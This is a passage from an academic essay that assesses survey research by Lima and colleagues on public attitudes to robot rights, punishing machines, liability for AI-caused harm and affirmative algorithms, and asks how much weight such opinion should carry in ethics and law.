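Other researchers have objected to surveys about AI in general, rather than to Lima's in particular. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, a paper for the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers that contained such surveys. Fourteen of the papers claimed a representative sample, often without making clear what that meant, and 38 did not report testing their questions beforehand. Almost all collected their data only once. Of the 58 mainly quantitative studies in these papers, nine came with interviews or other qualitative work.

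Lima's studies compare well with others in how their questionnaires were tested. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha interviewed six people as they filled in a draft of the bail questionnaire, then rewrote some of the statements. The AI Act team ran a pilot and had native speakers check the translations.

Mechanical Turk workers do not represent the American public. In the robot rights study, 48% called themselves liberal and 28% conservative, and liberals were more favourable to robot rights. Lima and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 164 people whose gender, age and region matched the national population. The two samples ranked the rights similarly, with a correlation of 0.86 before the messages and 0.66 after them (1 would be an identical order). But the team had to redesign the survey for the new platform and did not compare exact levels of support, so the check mainly confirms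 which rights people favour more than others. It was meant only to test the sample and used the same messages, so the worries about one-sidedness remain.

A sample with quotas for age and gender can still be unbalanced in other ways. In the AI Act survey, 20% of the people analysed, and 32% of those in Spain, reported training or work experience in a field related to computing. That is a high share for a study of laypeople, although it makes the flat risk ratings harder to attribute to ignorance of technology alone.

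Lima and colleagues anticipated the objection about timing. Their survey predates ChatGPT, and they wrote in 2020 that a study like theirs needs repeating as the technology advances. If people who now use AI every day gave similar answers to the same questions, it would be much harder to call those answers unformed. The wording would have to stay the same, though, because it mattered so much the first time.

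The mixed methods that Lima and Cha recommended would help most with the AI Act results, if researchers followed the survey with interviews. They could ask twenty people why they thought a book summariser put fair trials at risk, and what they meant by regulating it "in some way". The answers could give policymakers information that another thousand ratings would not.

Tahaei and colleagues also raise an objection that better questions would not resolve. They cite a 1969 ladder of citizen participation that places surveys on the fourth of eight rungs, "consultation". Respondents supply data but have no say in how researchers interpret it. This is a problem for Lima and Cha's argument that the people most affected by AI must have a say in its regulation, because surveys give them little say.

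Lima and Cha's workshop paper made a more ambitious proposal for forums where all stakeholders, including the public, would discuss the responsibility gap. Participants could hear the cases for and against legal personhood for robots, and ask what a regulation would cost before endorsing it. The organisers would still have to decide which experts to invite and what to tell participants at the start.

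## Whether survey results should carry weight in ethics and law

Even if a flawless survey found that 80% of people think no AI system should ever have rights, those people could still be wrong. David Hume complained in 1740 that moralists move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. A survey result shows only what people believe. Anyone drawing a moral conclusion from it needs a further premise, for example that these people are likely to be right or that the matter is theirs to decide.

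### Majorities and moral status

A crowd is likely to be right on some questions. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, recall a contest where people guessed the weight of an ox and their average came very close. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because an ox has one weight that anyone can check. But some moral questions depend on facts. If moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain, then a robot's moral status depends on a fact about the robot, even if nobody knows how to measure it.

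A majority vote is no evidence that a machine is sentient, because the public has no obvious way of knowing whether it is. The mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority's reliability depends on how likely each voter is to be right. If 10,001 people each have an independent 51% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they each have a 49% chance, it will be right about 2% of the time. Unlike the people at the contest, who could look at the ox, survey respondents have never compared a sentient machine with one that isn't. Many of them also get their ideas from the same films, so their errors are not independent.

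Majorities have also been badly wrong about moral status. Many societies accepted slavery and denied women the vote, and Talat and colleagues point out that most people in some parts of Europe still hold hostile views of the Roma. Such errors are a reason to distrust the opposition to robot rights that Lima's survey found, but not a reason to think that robots deserve rights, since majorities have also been right to deny moral status to many things.

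Lima could reply that the survey was mostly about legal personhood, which is a social choice. Lawmakers made companies legal persons without asking whether companies can suffer. Legislatures can also assign legal rights and duties separately, so they could let a robot hold insurance and face lawsuits but give it no other rights. Whether this would be a good arrangement depends partly on what people want from their courts and which risks they will accept, which researchers can learn from a survey.

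This reply works well for contracts and assets but less well for protection from cruelty. If a machine could suffer, a law that let its owner torment it would wrong the machine, however popular the law was. Even where a society is free to choose, a survey does not count as its choice, because voters cannot remove 1,270 people on Mechanical Turk as they can a legislature that chooses badly.

The philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh would argue that moral standing arises from social relations rather than from a hidden property such as sentience, much as a family's dog has a standing in the household that a stray does not. If they are right, people's attitudes to machines are part of what gives machines moral standing, and data on those attitudes are directly relevant to the normative question.

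Slavery is a problem for this view too, because slaveholding societies had settled relations with the people they enslaved. A relational theorist has to say that some relations are better than others, and can't use current opinion to decide which. In 2021, Lima, Cha and two co-authors tested a small part of the idea and found no significant evidence that interacting with AI-generated art changed the moral standing people gave to the system that made it. But a few minutes of interaction is hardly a relationship, so the result is weak evidence against Gunkel and Coeckelbergh.

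### The wish to punish machines

A regulator who accepts that the public should have a say still needs to know what the public wants. This is difficult when people seem to want incompatible things, as Lima and colleagues found in their punishment study. In that study, 3,315 Americans read about a harm in medicine or war. The agent that caused it was an AI program, a robot or a human, either supervised by a human or completely autonomous. They then rated the agent from 0 to 3.

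| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserved punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of the act | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish machines less than humans, but still to a considerable degree. Yet on a five-point scale centred on zero, they mostly denied that punishment would deter the machine from future offences (−0.75) or achieve retribution (−0.89). They also opposed letting machines hold assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to compensate anyone, and opposed giving them physical independence (−0.55), which Lima and colleagues consider a precondition for criminal punishment. A replication with 244 demographically representative participants had similar results.

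Some of this conflict is probably between people rather than within them. The punishment ratings for machines had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.28, compared with 1.12 if equal numbers had chosen each of the four answers, so a large share must have chosen the extremes. People who expected punishment to deter also tended to give higher punishment ratings, but the correlation was only 0.34, and Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted to punish machines regardless of whether it would work.

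Wanting to punish a machine is not always inconsistent. The deterrence question asked only about the machine's own future offences, but someone might want to punish it to warn others or to teach people that the act was wrong, and Lima and colleagues raise both possibilities. Destroying a robot also doesn't require it to own anything. The clearest inconsistency would be wanting a machine to pay its victim but not letting it have money, and the published averages don't show how many people hold both views.

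Another possible explanation, that participants understood "punish" to mean something like "retrain", is a poor one. They did believe that machines could learn from their wrongdoing (0.55), but this belief had almost no correlation with how much they punished (−0.02).

### Whether to satisfy the wish

John Danaher predicted this kind of conflict in 2016. He argued that people look for a culprit when they suffer harm, and that robots will cause more and more harm. But a robot can't deserve punishment, and often its makers won't deserve it either. Danaher calls the result a retribution gap and worries that people will punish scapegoats or lose trust in the law. The punishment study supports his prediction about what people want, but it does not measure scapegoating or trust.

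Steven Kraaijeveld replied in 2020 that the wish for retribution cannot justify punishment when nobody deserves it. He compares this wish to an implicit bias, which people can learn to control and have a duty to control. On this view, the wish recorded in the survey is a target for public education. Lima and colleagues allow that people might have to learn to restrain such intuitions.

Henrik Skaug Sætra proposes a more practical test, under which a conflict between intuitions and institutions is dangerous only if it destabilises the institutions. There is little evidence that this one does. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, mention that people vandalised self-driving cars after one had killed a pedestrian, but some vandalism need not destabilise a legal system. *In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, warns that rules of responsibility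 lose compliance and legitimacy if they seem unintuitive. However, the two experiments it describes measured only whom people held responsible.

One of their results shows why adjusting the law to fit intuition would be awkward. Participants read about an AI triage tool that misclassified a patient, who then died. They held the nurse about equally responsible whether the tool had needed the nurse's approval or the nurse could only step in when necessary. Regulators care a great deal about this distinction, and they have a reason to even though laypeople overlook it, because a nurse who must approve every decision has more chances to stop a bad one.

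Sætra's test also seems too narrow. Nguyen and colleagues found a shift of fault from AI systems to victims, which could deprive victims of compensation even in a stable court system. So the public's wish to blame machines can matter for policy even if it is mistaken and never threatens an institution.

Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, are more sympathetic to the wish itself. They call Lima's punishment research vital and want to extend it to more scenarios and to what people do as well as what they say. They cite an experiment in which people gave up some of their own reward to reduce the reward of a computer program that had cheated them. The participants later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

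Ungless and colleagues fear a "satisfaction gap", in which the law punishes the wrong party, or no one, and leaves victims and the public dissatisfied. They argue that condemning the machine has value even if it does nothing else, and that victims can't decide to feel satisfied by the punishment of a developer. They grant that the harm could be serious, since companies might use a punishable machine to avoid blame, and they call for research before any change in the law.

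Relief for victims is a real benefit, and surveys could help estimate it. But Ungless and colleagues count victims and onlookers together as "the public", and someone who reads a paragraph about a stranger's injury needs relief much less than the person who was hurt. There may also be easier ways to provide it. Lima and colleagues ask whether punishing the manufacturer would reduce people's wish to punish the machine, which researchers could test directly. Until they do, Kraaijeveld's position on punishment seems the strongest, though regulators should still plan for people's wish to punish machines, which he wants them to restrain.

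### Who should pay

People gave a more usable answer about money. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023), Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues asked 572 people how much they expected users and developers to pay in legal damages across 37 varied scenarios. Respondents expected both to pay, and developers to pay more. Lima and Cha describe the study again in *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, and add that laypeople think developers should bear the largest share in most cases.

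A court could act on this answer without inventing a new kind of legal person. The answer also fits the finding in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) that participants judged the developer to be a major cause of the harm despite being distant from it. It also fits European Union law, which, as Nguyen and colleagues note, will apply strict liability, requiring no proof of carelessness, to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

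The case for listening to the public is also stronger here than on sentience, because several ways of dividing a loss may be fair and a society has to pick one. Still, the expected damages depended partly on how morally wrong people thought the act was. Compensation is supposed to make up for what the victim lost, so some participants may have used it to punish. A legislature could accept the public's view that developers should usually pay most and still let courts set the amount by the size of the loss.

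### Whose opinion counts

Lima and Cha want people with a stake in AI to have a say, but a stake can distort judgment. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima and Redmiles, 2024) describes an art competition with 432 participants, some of whom made images with AI while others judged them. People overrated the quality, creativity and effort of their own images, especially when money depended on the ratings. Some of these qualities matter in copyright law, so a regulator who asked AI users about them would partly be measuring self-interest.

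Giving priority to marginalised groups, as Lima's 2025 CV suggests, raises a different problem. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) showed 716 people a hiring algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants. Everyone tended to consider it unfair. But information about historical injustice in hiring made White participants more negative about the algorithm and participants from racial minorities more positive, perhaps because it made human recruiters look worse by comparison. A regulator who told minority respondents about this history and then followed their opinion would be somewhat more lenient towards a system that harms some of them.

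On other questions, the result depends on who is surveyed. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 people about affirmative algorithms, which favour historically marginalised groups. Nearly everyone liked algorithms that ignored group membership and disliked those that favoured the privileged. Opinions of affirmative algorithms split by politics for hiring and by race for bail. Liberals rated affirmative hiring algorithms as highly as neutral ones, while conservatives rated them as badly as discriminatory ones.

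Lima and colleagues trace the split partly to disagreement about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Anyone applying a rule that gives marginalised people's opinions more weight would first have to settle that disagreement. Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions were systematically unjust did not change their views of affirmative algorithms, which suggests that more information won't easily resolve the disagreement.

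### Ways of combining opinion with principle

Talat and colleagues give the most sceptical account of how opinion should enter ethics. They criticise Delphi, an AI model that other researchers trained on crowd workers' moral judgments so that it could judge new situations, and compare it with the Moral Machine. They do not discuss Lima. They call turning existing judgments into rules "populism without democracy", and argue that an average of moral judgments tends to reflect the status quo and leaves out the debate and dissent through which a society improves its ethics.

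This objection allows for surveys, because Talat and colleagues accept that data on moral judgments can help describe what a population thinks. Lima and Cha also include philosophers in their loop and share the worry about treating modelled judgments as objective truths. The criticism applies to Lima's work mainly where it treats average opinion as a target for the law, as when the AI Act study recommends bringing regulation closer to public opinion.

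Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane defended a middle position in 2021, using the Moral Machine as their case. They treat public preferences as one input to a process of seeking coherence between people's attitudes and competing ethical principles. In their view, policymakers may use the preferences that pass this test and disregard the rest. Policymakers should also give public opinion more weight where reasonable people disagree about the ethics than where there is a consensus.

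Lima and Cha's model lacks a rule of this kind, but such a rule would sort some of Lima's results quite well. There are several reasons to make developers pay the most, since they profit from the product and are often best placed to make it safer. Most theories give little support to punishing the machine. A machine that understands nothing can't deserve punishment, and the public doubts that punishment would deter it.

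The procedure is less helpful on affirmative algorithms. Ethicists reasonably disagree about them, so public opinion should have a large role, but the public disagrees too. Someone also has to choose which ethical theories to include in the test, and they can't use a survey to do it.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich opposes broader public participation in general, though he does not address surveys like Lima's. He argues that participation is expensive, duplicates existing institutions and can overlook its own moral problems. He would rather make the agencies and officials who already govern AI more democratic. Expense is a weak objection to an online questionnaire, but it does apply to the public forums that Lima and Cha proposed. His alternative also suggests that survey results could sensibly go to officials who have to answer for how they use them.

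Lima's position is compatible with much of this. In the punishment paper, Lima and colleagues repeat other researchers' warning against adopting public opinion wholesale and add only that lawmakers should not reject it "without consideration". They do not explain how to tell which opinions to discount. A regulator who dismisses the wish to punish machines but accepts the wish to make developers pay needs a reason other than popularity for treating them differently, since both are popular.
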